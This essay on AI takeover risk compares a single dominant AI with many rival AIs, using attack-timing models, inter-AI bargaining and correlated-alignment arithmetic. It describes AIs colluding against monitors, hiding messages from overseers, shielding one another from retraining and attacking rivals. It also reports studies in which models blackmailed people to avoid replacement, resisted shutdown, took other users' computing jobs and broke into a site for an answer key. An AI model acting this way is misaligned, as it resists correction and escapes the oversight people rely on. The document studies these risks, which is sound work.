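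He also doubts that we can learn much about the goals real systems will have by counting possible goals. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could have committed many crimes against her instead, such as robbery, blackmail or murder, but it isn't just luck that they didn't. Upbringing and moral learning make some values much more likely than others, and training could do the same for AI.

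The theorem about shutdown has a further weakness. Suppose designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent could never leave, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The same counting argument would then imply that most agents would choose to count sheep forever. An intelligent agent would presumably notice that these states were much alike, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

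Thorstad's evidence about language models is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. Its answer was no, and it gave sensible moral reasons. A model's answer about an imaginary case may not match its behaviour during a long task. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in search of an answer key went far beyond what their developers wanted, in pursuit of a very narrow goal. They didn't try to take control of society, though, so the incident is better evidence that AIs will seize useful resources than that they will disempower humanity.

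Other philosophers question parts of the thesis. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, even a perfectly rational AI might let its developers retrain it.

### Why the chance of total control matters

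Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, including results it can only make more or less likely. If one option lets an agent do everything another option allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the extra ability helps with every possible goal, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and may accept some risk to get it.

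In real choices, one option rarely gives an agent more power for every goal. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have to choose between a veto and a boost. The veto would let it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The boost would let it raise any one outcome to 50%, leaving the others at about 17% each. An agent that fears only one outcome should choose the veto, which removes the danger completely. If it instead wants only one outcome, it should choose the boost, because the veto would give that outcome just a 33% chance. We therefore can't predict the choice without knowing something about what the agent wants.

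An agent with almost complete control could bring about nearly any outcome, which would help with nearly any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power than about AIs in a multipolar world. When no system can hope to dominate, seeking power is risky and may mean giving up other things the system values.

This favours having several systems, because rivals may make each AI less tempted to seek control without changing its goals. The benefit lasts only while the systems stay close in capability. If one gets far enough ahead to defeat the rest, near-absolute power becomes available to it again, and there is more reason to expect it to seize that power.

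An agent can sometimes have power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all give way if anyone asked for different toppings, so each has complete power over the order. AIs with conflicting goals probably wouldn't give way like this, and one could then get what it wants only by preventing the others from getting what they want.

### Rivals as threats and obstacles

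An AI deciding whether to attack its rivals has to compare an attack with leaving them alone. Let p be its chance of winning. Let V be the value it places on victory, F the value of a failed attack and N the value of not attacking. If V is larger than F, attacking is better when

p > (N − F)/(V − F).

A rival that might attack later lowers N, because peace is worth less if it may not last. A smaller chance of victory is then enough to justify an attack. But a rival that can defend itself lowers p, which makes attacking less attractive. The table shows the chance of victory an AI would need before attacking, using made-up values with victory worth 100.

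| Consequence of a failed attack | Rival seems peaceful (N = 60) | Rival may attack later (N = 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of trade (F = 40) | 33% | 8% |
| Destruction of the attacker (F = 0) | 60% | 45% |

Fear of a rival can make an AI attack with only a small chance of winning if a failed attack would do it little harm. The same fear has less effect if failure would mean the AI's destruction, so it matters a great deal whether the rival can retaliate as well as survive.

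Fear of rivals can change an AI's behaviour well before any attack. An AI that expects others to overtake it has reason to improve itself quickly, perhaps without checking carefully that the improved version will keep its goals. It may hide its abilities until it can defend itself, which would also make those abilities harder for people to detect. If its advantage is shrinking, it has reason to attack early.

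### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use timing to estimate who would win. In their basic model, an attack permanently disables any system that hasn't finished its defence, while a finished defence protects against every later attack. The leader wins if its attack time is shorter than its lead (which they call the lag) plus the follower's defence time. The lead gives an attacker an advantage even if defence takes no longer than attack.

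Suppose the leader is ready to begin its attack on day 0. If it is 60 days ahead, the follower can start preparing its defence on day 60 and finish on day 63. With a six-day attack, the leader wins long before then. If the leader is 15 days ahead, the follower finishes its defence on day 18, and a 30-day attack ends 12 days too late.

Those are average times, and the real ones could be shorter or longer. In their second example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat all three as normally distributed, with a standard deviation of three days for both the lead and the attack time and one day for the defence time. The difference that decides the contest then has a standard deviation of

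√(3² + 3² + 1²) = 4.4 days.

The leader has to make up an average gap of 12 days, or about 2.75 standard deviations, and its chance of doing so is 0.3%. If the average lead changes and everything else stays the same, the formula gives these results:

| Average lead | Leader's chance of ending up alone |
|---|---|
| 15 days | 0.3% |
| 20 days | 5% |
| 25 days | 32% |
| 30 days | 75% |
| 35 days | 97% |

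Adding 15 days to a 20-day lead changes the outcome from probably multipolar to almost certainly unipolar. The change is this sharp only because the example assumes we know the lead and the attack time quite precisely, with standard deviations of three days. If the standard deviations were 15 days, the leader's chance with a 15-day lead would be about 29%. The wider range is more plausible because nobody has measured how long such an attack would take.

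The attack and defence times may depend on how much each side invests. Suppose a system has 100 security flaws and an attacker finds one at random. A defender that has fixed one flaw has a 1% chance of stopping the attack, while a defender that has fixed 95 has a 95% chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that cyberattack is easier than defence when both sides invest little, but that defence may do better as investment grows. Automated tools that find and repair flaws could therefore make it more likely that several systems survive, and would also help people protect themselves from AIs.

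The model is less useful for predicting conflict between AIs and people. People don't go through an AI takeoff, so there is no comparable lead to measure. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also expect disempowering humanity to be more like a conventional war than a cyberattack that disables a single system.

### What makes an AI defend instead of attack

In a fuller version of the model, each AI weighs its chance of success against what it could gain or lose. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a leader to attack in most cases unless failure carries a substantial penalty. Rivals could impose that penalty by refusing to trade with the leader or by retaliating. A follower will usually prepare a defence, because it would lose much more by being disabled than by preparing.

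Designers could also reduce how much an AI would gain from seizing power. An AI that could fully satisfy its goals with modest resources would get little more from ruling everything than from a peaceful share. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe this as giving an AI a bounded utility function, which limits how much it can value any outcome. A bound doesn't guarantee restraint, however. Bostrom's paperclip maker had a limited goal but could still find a use for extra resources if gathering them had no downside.

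More rivals make complete victory harder, because an attacker has to defeat all of them and divide its resources among more attacks, which could lengthen each one. If it has an 80% chance against each rival and the results are independent, its chance of defeating all of them is 51% with three rivals and 33% with five. But rivals with similar software may share a flaw, in which case beating one could be nearly enough to beat them all. Each extra rival is also another system that might attack, so every AI has more reason to build a defence.

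Uncertainty about who is ahead has a similar effect. A follower can win by attacking only if its attack time plus the leader's lead is shorter than the leader's defence time. Suppose an attack takes ten days, a defence takes five and the lead is eight. The leader can win, because its ten-day attack is shorter than the follower's defence time plus the lead, which is 13 days. The follower can't, because its attack time plus the lead is 18 days and the leader needs only five to defend itself. An AI that thought it had an even chance of being the leader would therefore put its chance of victory at no more than 50%, and would have to allow for being attacked while it prepared.

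Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest keeping AIs uncertain about their rivals' abilities. This would be risky for people, because the same secrecy could hide dangerous abilities from inspectors and each side might overestimate its own strength. Research on human conflict often finds that better information helps prevent war, because it lets opponents agree on terms that reflect their real strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a different conclusion because they assume AIs can't make agreements that hold.

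They are also cautious about increasing the number of AI projects. More projects would probably shorten the lead, but would make it harder for people to detect and disable a dangerous system or to agree not to build one. A more varied group of AIs might trade more and be harder for one attacker to defeat, but the same alignment method might not work on all of them.

### Deals between AIs

Rival AIs might avoid a war by dividing the resources they want. Suppose two equally strong systems each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources in dispute. By fighting, each would get 40% of the original resources on average. Both would do better under any agreement that gave each more than 40%.

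The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational opponents may still fight if each has private information about its own strength and a reason to mislead the other, or if they cannot commit to a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would arise between AIs. A follower might give the leader some of its resources in return for peace, and the leader, made stronger by the deal, might attack anyway.

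Bostrom suggested that an AI could earn others' trust by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and letting them verify the change. Agents generally protect their existing goals, but doing so would be rational because a trustworthy agent could make better deals. Verifying the change would be difficult, since researchers can only partly interpret the billions of numbers that make up current AI systems. One AI would need much better methods to confirm what another really wanted.

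Two AIs might go further and merge their goals. Together they could design and inspect a successor that gave some weight to what each wanted, then transfer their resources to it. If a war would badly damage both, they might prefer this successor to fighting. A world of rival AIs could then become a world with one dominant AI without either side defeating the other. The timing of a merger would also be hard to predict from the AIs' relative strength, because equal rivals might gain the most from merging.

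Deals and mergers between AIs could spare people the damage of a war, but they might leave people with nothing. If one AI cared about people and held half the power, it could insist that the agreement protect them. If neither AI cared, people would need something to bargain with, such as control of chip factories or the ability to help one side defeat the other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that people could sometimes gain influence as part of a coalition, as small states do. But small states have armies, votes and territory to offer, and people might have little that advanced AIs still needed.

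### Can people prevent collusion?

Drexler's case for using competing AI systems depends on preventing such cooperation when it would harm people. Besides giving the systems different training and opposing tasks, he relies on limiting their chances to conspire. If a system handles one task at a time, keeps no memory between tasks and has no private way to contact the others, it has little chance to agree on anything with them.

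These conditions make a conspiracy fragile because it fails if anyone speaks up. Suppose each of five critics has a 70% chance of staying silent about a dangerous plan. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stay silent is only 17%. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is still 70%. Adding critics therefore makes silence less likely in the independent case, but not when the critics are identical copies.

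AIs could also collude without making an agreement. Companies sometimes keep prices high without discussing them, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its prices. AIs that met repeatedly might protect one another in the same way. Suppose staying silent is worth 2 to an AI at each meeting, while reporting its partner is worth 3 once and ends the arrangement. Staying silent is better if the chance of another meeting is always above one in three. If developers raise the reward for reporting to 10, staying silent is better only if that chance is always above 80%. If the AIs never meet again, reporting is better in both cases. Removing memory between tasks could therefore matter as much as offering larger rewards.

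Yudkowsky and others doubt that measures against collusion, such as rewarding one AI for reporting another, would restrain superintelligent systems. Two AIs might predict each other's choices well enough to cooperate without exchanging messages, or they might hide messages in work that looks ordinary to people. If people would retrain both AIs after discovering their real goals, each would also have a strong reason to protect the other. A reward for reporting would have little effect on an AI that expected to gain far more by helping to take control.

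Drexler's argument is most convincing for systems that care about completing limited tasks and have no plans for the distant future. A system like this, acting as a critic of another AI, would gain nothing from that AI's success years later. The argument is less convincing for systems that already share a long-term interest in escaping human control. Competition may also push developers away from the conditions he assumes, because customers want agents that remember earlier work and can contact other agents.

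### Tests of power-seeking and cooperation

Most tests of power-seeking put a single model in a situation where it could protect itself or its goal by doing something harmful. In 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email and let them discover that the company planned to replace them. In one version, five of the models each tried to blackmail the person responsible in about 80% to 96% of runs. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the replacement, so these rates don't show how often models would do this in ordinary work.

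Also in 2025, Palisade Research tested whether models would let a computer shut them down before they had finished a set of problems. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The result fits the theory that an agent may resist shutdown just to finish a task. But the drop suggests that much of the interference in the first test came from unclear priorities, and that instructions can outweigh any incentive the task creates.

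Researchers have less evidence about how models treat rivals. In the 2026 experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, some agents cut other users' computing jobs without asking. Nobody had given these agents a goal of dominating the others, so the experiments show that agents can take resources from one another while pursuing an ordinary task. The other jobs were obstacles, and the agents had no reason to fear the systems running them.

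The agents often failed to coordinate, which is some evidence that today's models don't easily form effective groups by themselves. It is weaker evidence that models won't deliberately collude, because these agents had nothing to gain by deceiving people together.

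## How widely outcomes vary on each path

If developers can't be sure that a particular AI is aligned, having several systems spreads the risk instead of staking everything on one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that every new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the large number, because people would then almost certainly have some powerful AIs on their side.

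On average, aligned systems hold 10% of the power whether there is one dominant AI or several rivals. Having more systems only makes that share more predictable, so the benefit depends on how many aligned systems people need.

### How many aligned systems are enough

If ten equally powerful systems each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The chance is 26% for at least two and 7% for at least three. Ten systems are therefore much safer than one if a single aligned system can protect people, but slightly more dangerous if protecting them takes three. If one misaligned system is enough to cause a disaster, all ten have to be aligned, and the chance of that is one in ten billion.

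The table shows the chance that people get the share of aligned systems they need.

| Share that has to be aligned | One system | Ten systems | A hundred systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| At least 20% | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| At least 30% | 10% | 7% | Practically zero |
| All of them | 10% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

With a hundred independent systems, the aligned share is nearly always between 4% and 16%. More systems therefore help if people can manage with a share below 4%, and hurt if they need one above 16%.

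Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that people could survive as long as a "critical mass" of systems was aligned. How many that takes probably depends on the danger. If only one of ten systems were aligned, it might hold off cyberattacks by the other nine but not an engineered disease, and the nine might also join forces against it.

Having more systems helps less as alignment gets easier. If each system has a 90% chance of being aligned, adding others can raise the chance that at least one is aligned by at most ten percentage points, while the chance that ten systems are all aligned is only 35%. The thought experiment should appeal most to people who expect the majority of AIs to be misaligned, but they must also believe that a small aligned minority can hold out against the rest.

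### How much the aligned share varies

The systems may not be independent. Let p be the chance that each one is aligned, N the number of systems, and ρ the correlation between them. The correlation is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always all aligned or all misaligned. For equally powerful systems,

variance of the aligned share = p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the aligned share typically is from its average. With p at 0.1, it is 0.30 for one system and 0.09 for ten independent ones. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation for ten systems rises to 0.22, about what it would be for 1.8 independent systems. Adding more systems then reduces it very little, to 0.21 with a hundred systems or any larger number.

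Unequal power has a similar effect. If one of ten independent systems holds half the power and the other nine share the rest equally, the standard deviation of the aligned share of power is 0.16, about the same as for 3.6 equally powerful independent systems.

Correlation doesn't always make people less safe. Suppose there is an even chance that all ten systems have the same fate and an even chance that they are independent, which gives a correlation of 0.5. The chances of getting enough aligned systems are then:

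| Aligned systems needed | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | All alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| At least two | 26% | 18% | 10% |
| At least three | 7.0% | 8.5% | 10% |
| All ten | Practically zero | 5% | 10% |

If AI systems tend to fail together, there is less chance that at least one of them will be good. But this correlation helps when a single bad system can ruin everything, because similar systems are more likely to all be good.

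### Why systems might turn out alike

Some alignment researchers expect the correlation to be high because of how companies build AI. Training a frontier model costs far more than running it, so its developer can run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to rent the model than to train their own. A company or government that does train its own will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Once AIs help build their successors, they may pass their goals on to them, good or bad. Less cautious developers might join when the technology gets cheaper, but by then their systems would be much weaker than the best ones.

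If this is right, aligned and misaligned AIs will rarely exist at the same time. The outcome would depend almost entirely on the first advanced system, even if takeoff was slow and dozens of companies took part. People might also get less warning. In a varied group, a misaligned system might act too early because another could act first, or because its developers could soon replace it with a system that had different goals. Misaligned systems that shared the same goals could wait.

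The history of weapons offers some support for this view. British, German and Japanese fighter planes of the Second World War were mostly metal-skinned monoplanes with propellers, because any country that flew a clearly worse design risked defeat. But the Manhattan Project developed two quite different atomic bombs at once, since nobody knew which would work. AI developers might similarly try many approaches while alignment is unsolved, and copy one another only after somebody succeeds.

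Critics of this argument replied that systems can share an algorithm without sharing goals. Developers train models further for particular jobs, and a model trained to run a company may end up with different priorities from one trained to predict the shapes of proteins. A company that copies a rival's methods might also leave out the expensive safety work. People who expect the systems to be similar doubt that training for a particular job would change the underlying goals of a very general model. There is little evidence either way, because no model has yet had the stable, long-term goals they have in mind.

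Similar AI systems wouldn't necessarily get along. People are built much alike and still fight wars, and even exact copies of an AI may serve different owners. A world of AIs with the same alignment could therefore have the drawbacks of both paths, with the outcome depending on whether that one alignment works and the AIs still able to fight each other.

### Shared methods, shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, studied a related problem within a single AI. Developers often combine several safety techniques, hoping that one will work if the others fail. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

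Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, training it on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one were three of the cheapest techniques, and they shared almost all their weaknesses.

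Similarly, ten companies that rely on these techniques could all fail for the same reason. One alternative that Dung and Mai consider is an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. It avoids most of the shared weaknesses but would probably be less capable for some time, so they doubt that private companies would risk falling behind to build it. Competition could therefore increase the number of systems while making them more alike, which would undo much of the benefit of having several. A publicly funded project might have more freedom to try something different.

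Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies more on judgement than on experiments. They advise that a technique that fails more often can be worth having if it fails in different circumstances, which is still useful for thinking about rival systems. Suppose that unusual methods made ten systems independent but cut each one's chance of being aligned from 10% to 8%. There would be a 57% chance that at least one was aligned, compared with 38% for the more reliable systems in the half-correlated example.

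### Similar mistakes in today's models

Researchers can check whether current models make the same mistakes, but they can't measure whether superhuman AIs will be misaligned together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

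Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent voters that would give the same amount of information is

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which is about 2.2 for the nine models. Even an unlimited number of models with this correlation would be worth only 2.6. Differences in how hard the questions were explained only a small part of the shortfall.

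Shared mistakes are hard to notice because the models' agreement looks like confirmation. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent voters of similar accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* therefore recommends treating unanimous agreement on an unfamiliar problem as a possible warning sign. If several companies' models all rated a new system safe, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

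Using models from different developers makes their errors somewhat less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check labels for online shopping data. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a much higher correlation. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because good forecasters will all look wrong when something unlikely happens.

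The consequences of similar behaviour depend on what the systems have in common. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading decisions and measured the part of each decision that wasn't a response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, but sharing a developer made no significant difference. Averaging across models, however many, could remove only about half of the variance.

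Ross and colleagues then put AI traders into a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, more AI traders brought prices closer to true values. But when every AI trader read the same false commentary, which described the asset as overvalued by 25–30%, they pushed prices the wrong way. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its baseline. Some of that increase came from the shared misinformation rather than the traders' similar training, but real rival AIs would also read much of the same news.

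A backup model protects people from some of these failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that most application developers have backup models from other providers, so one provider's breakdown wouldn't stop everything. A backup helps much less if both models have the same flaw.

These correlations may be weak evidence about alignment, because a wrong answer on a test is different from a bad goal. Anthropic's 2025 experiments on blackmail are more directly relevant. Its account, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), reports that models from every major provider in the tests showed some willingness to do harm. However, the language models in Pham and colleagues' simulated race differed greatly in how often they made unsafe choices, so current training methods evidently allow large differences in conduct. Full independence seems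 a poor assumption given how often models err together, but nobody has good evidence for any particular value of ρ for the goals of much stronger systems.

### One gamble or a recurring one

The calculations so far treat safety as decided at one moment. The EA Forum reference entry *State vs. step risk* explains a distinction, which Bostrom appears to have introduced, between step risks, which come from moving into a new situation, and state risks, which come from staying in one. The chance of an asteroid strike is a state risk because it grows with every year that people go without a defence.

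Creating a dominant AI is mainly a step risk, meaning a risk people face once, during the transition. An aligned one could prevent later dangers, and people might never be able to correct a misaligned one. Creating several rivals is a step risk too, but people would then also face a risk of war or takeover every year. An annual risk of 1% adds up to 63% over a century, and one of 0.1% adds up to about 10%.

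A recurring risk can still be better than a one-time risk. If a single system has only a 10% chance of being aligned, people face a 90% chance of failure almost at once. Rivals with a 1% annual risk of failure would take about 229 years to reach the same cumulative risk. If the single system has a 90% chance of being aligned, the cumulative risk from rivals becomes greater after about 11 years. These figures leave out the risk of creating the rivals, which would shorten both periods.

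The annual risk may also change. If it starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the total risk over all future time is only about 14%, whereas a risk that stayed at 1% a year would give civilisation an average of only about a hundred more years. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) describes a common claim that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which it will either be secure or gone. To get through such a period, rivals would need to keep reducing the danger, perhaps through inspections, better defences and enforceable agreements.

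Rivals might also use the time to prepare for a single system. Suppose they spend 30 years on alignment research at a 1% annual risk, and the research raises the chance of building an aligned dominant AI from 10% to 50%. They have a 74% chance of surviving the 30 years, so their overall chance of success is 37%, nearly four times what it was at the start. If the research achieved nothing, the delay would reduce their chance from 10% to 7.4%.

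One dominant system might have recurring risks of its own. Its goals could change as it redesigned itself, or a worse group could take control of it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that putting ultimate power in one organisation encourages fierce competition within it, which often favours ruthless people. Concentrating power this way also creates a single point of failure for accidents, attacks and extortion. If a bad ruler had a 5% chance of taking over in each decade, the chance of a takeover within a century would be about 40%, and no outside power could remove that ruler. An aligned AI might prevent such a takeover, but only if its designers had built it to resist its controllers.

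### If racing lowers the odds

Competition could also lower p, the chance that any given system is aligned, because racing developers leave less time for safety work. But if one aligned system is enough to protect people, ten independent systems could still be safer than a single carefully built system with a 10% chance of being aligned. If p fell from 10% to 5%, the ten would have a 40% chance of including an aligned system. Their chance would match the single system's 10% only if p fell to about 1%.

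Other assumptions leave much less room for p to fall. In the half-correlated example, p can fall only to about 2%. If people need at least two aligned systems and the systems are independent, p can fall only to about 5.5%. If they need three, a single system is better even if racing does no harm.

These comparisons assume that the single system's developer wasn't racing. If the developer had won a race, people would have a hastily built system and only one chance for it to be aligned.

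### Is less variation better?

People who want to avoid the worst outcomes have a reason to prefer many systems, a predictable share of which would be aligned, while people who want the best outcome might prefer to gamble on one. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, and a future is worth 1 if aligned systems hold all the power and 0 if they hold none. One dominant system then has a 10% chance of producing a future worth 1, for an average value of 0.1. With a very large number of independent systems, aligned ones would hold almost exactly a tenth of the power. That could be worth more or less than 0.1, because a future's value may not be proportional to the share of power that aligned systems hold.

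| How value rises with the aligned share | One system | Very many independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the share | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Quickly at first (the square root of the share) | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Slowly at first (the square of the share) | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The first tenth of the world's power that aligned systems hold may be worth far more than the last, because a small part of the world's resources could be enough to prevent extinction and keep everyone comfortable. This holds only if the aligned systems can defend their share, since it is worth nothing if other systems can take it.

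Trade could also make a small share valuable. If one AI cares about people on Earth and another wants as much energy as possible from distant stars, each can give up something it hardly values for something it values a lot. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the most likely route to a mostly great future is trade and compromise among groups that only partly agree about morality. On that view, giving all power to one group is risky even if the group means well, because it might be wrong about what is valuable and have nobody to bargain with.

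But bargaining includes threats. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that a group could commit to creating things that others find terrible unless those others handed over resources. If some groups carried out such threats, the future could be worse than if nothing existed. A single ruler would have no equal to threaten. Someone mainly worried about outcomes worse than extinction might therefore prefer one system, even one unlikely to be aligned, as long as its likely failures involved indifference to people rather than cruelty.

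A single system could also produce terrible outcomes while working exactly as its owners wanted. Aschenbrenner feared that a hostile state could use superintelligence to make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable but point out that an American monopoly could give the same power to a dictator at home. Suppose any group that controls such a system has a 30% chance of becoming tyrannical. With one group, everyone has a 30% chance of living under tyranny. With ten independent groups, about three become tyrannical on average, but the chance that all ten do is about six in a million. If each group rules a tenth of the world, the expected number of victims is the same at first. But with ten groups, some free societies would almost certainly remain, and people could escape to them.

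Wars between AIs are a danger mainly on the path with several systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that people could become civilian casualties in a long conflict even if many of the AIs were aligned. They accept that if such conflicts were likely enough, a one-time gamble on a single system might be safer. If ten independent systems each had a 10% chance of being aligned, and one aligned system were enough to protect people in peacetime, a single system with the same chance of being aligned would be safer only if the chance of a ruinous war exceeded 85%. If each system had a 90% chance of being aligned, that threshold would fall to 10%. As developers get better at alignment, the comparison therefore depends more on whether AIs can avoid war.

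A predictable mix of systems doesn't guarantee a predictable future. Suppose each of a hundred independent systems has a 10% chance of being aligned, and people need at least ten aligned systems to survive. Their chance of survival is then only 55%, even though the aligned share hardly varies. Interactions between the systems add more uncertainty. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the choice between one system and several "a real dilemma". The results of competition between superintelligences are so hard to predict that nobody can be confident they will help people. But a single system would have absolute power, and whoever controlled it would be tempted to abuse that power. The book suggests that several AIs might negotiate a shared set of goals to protect the people they serve, but any mistake in those goals would then affect everyone.
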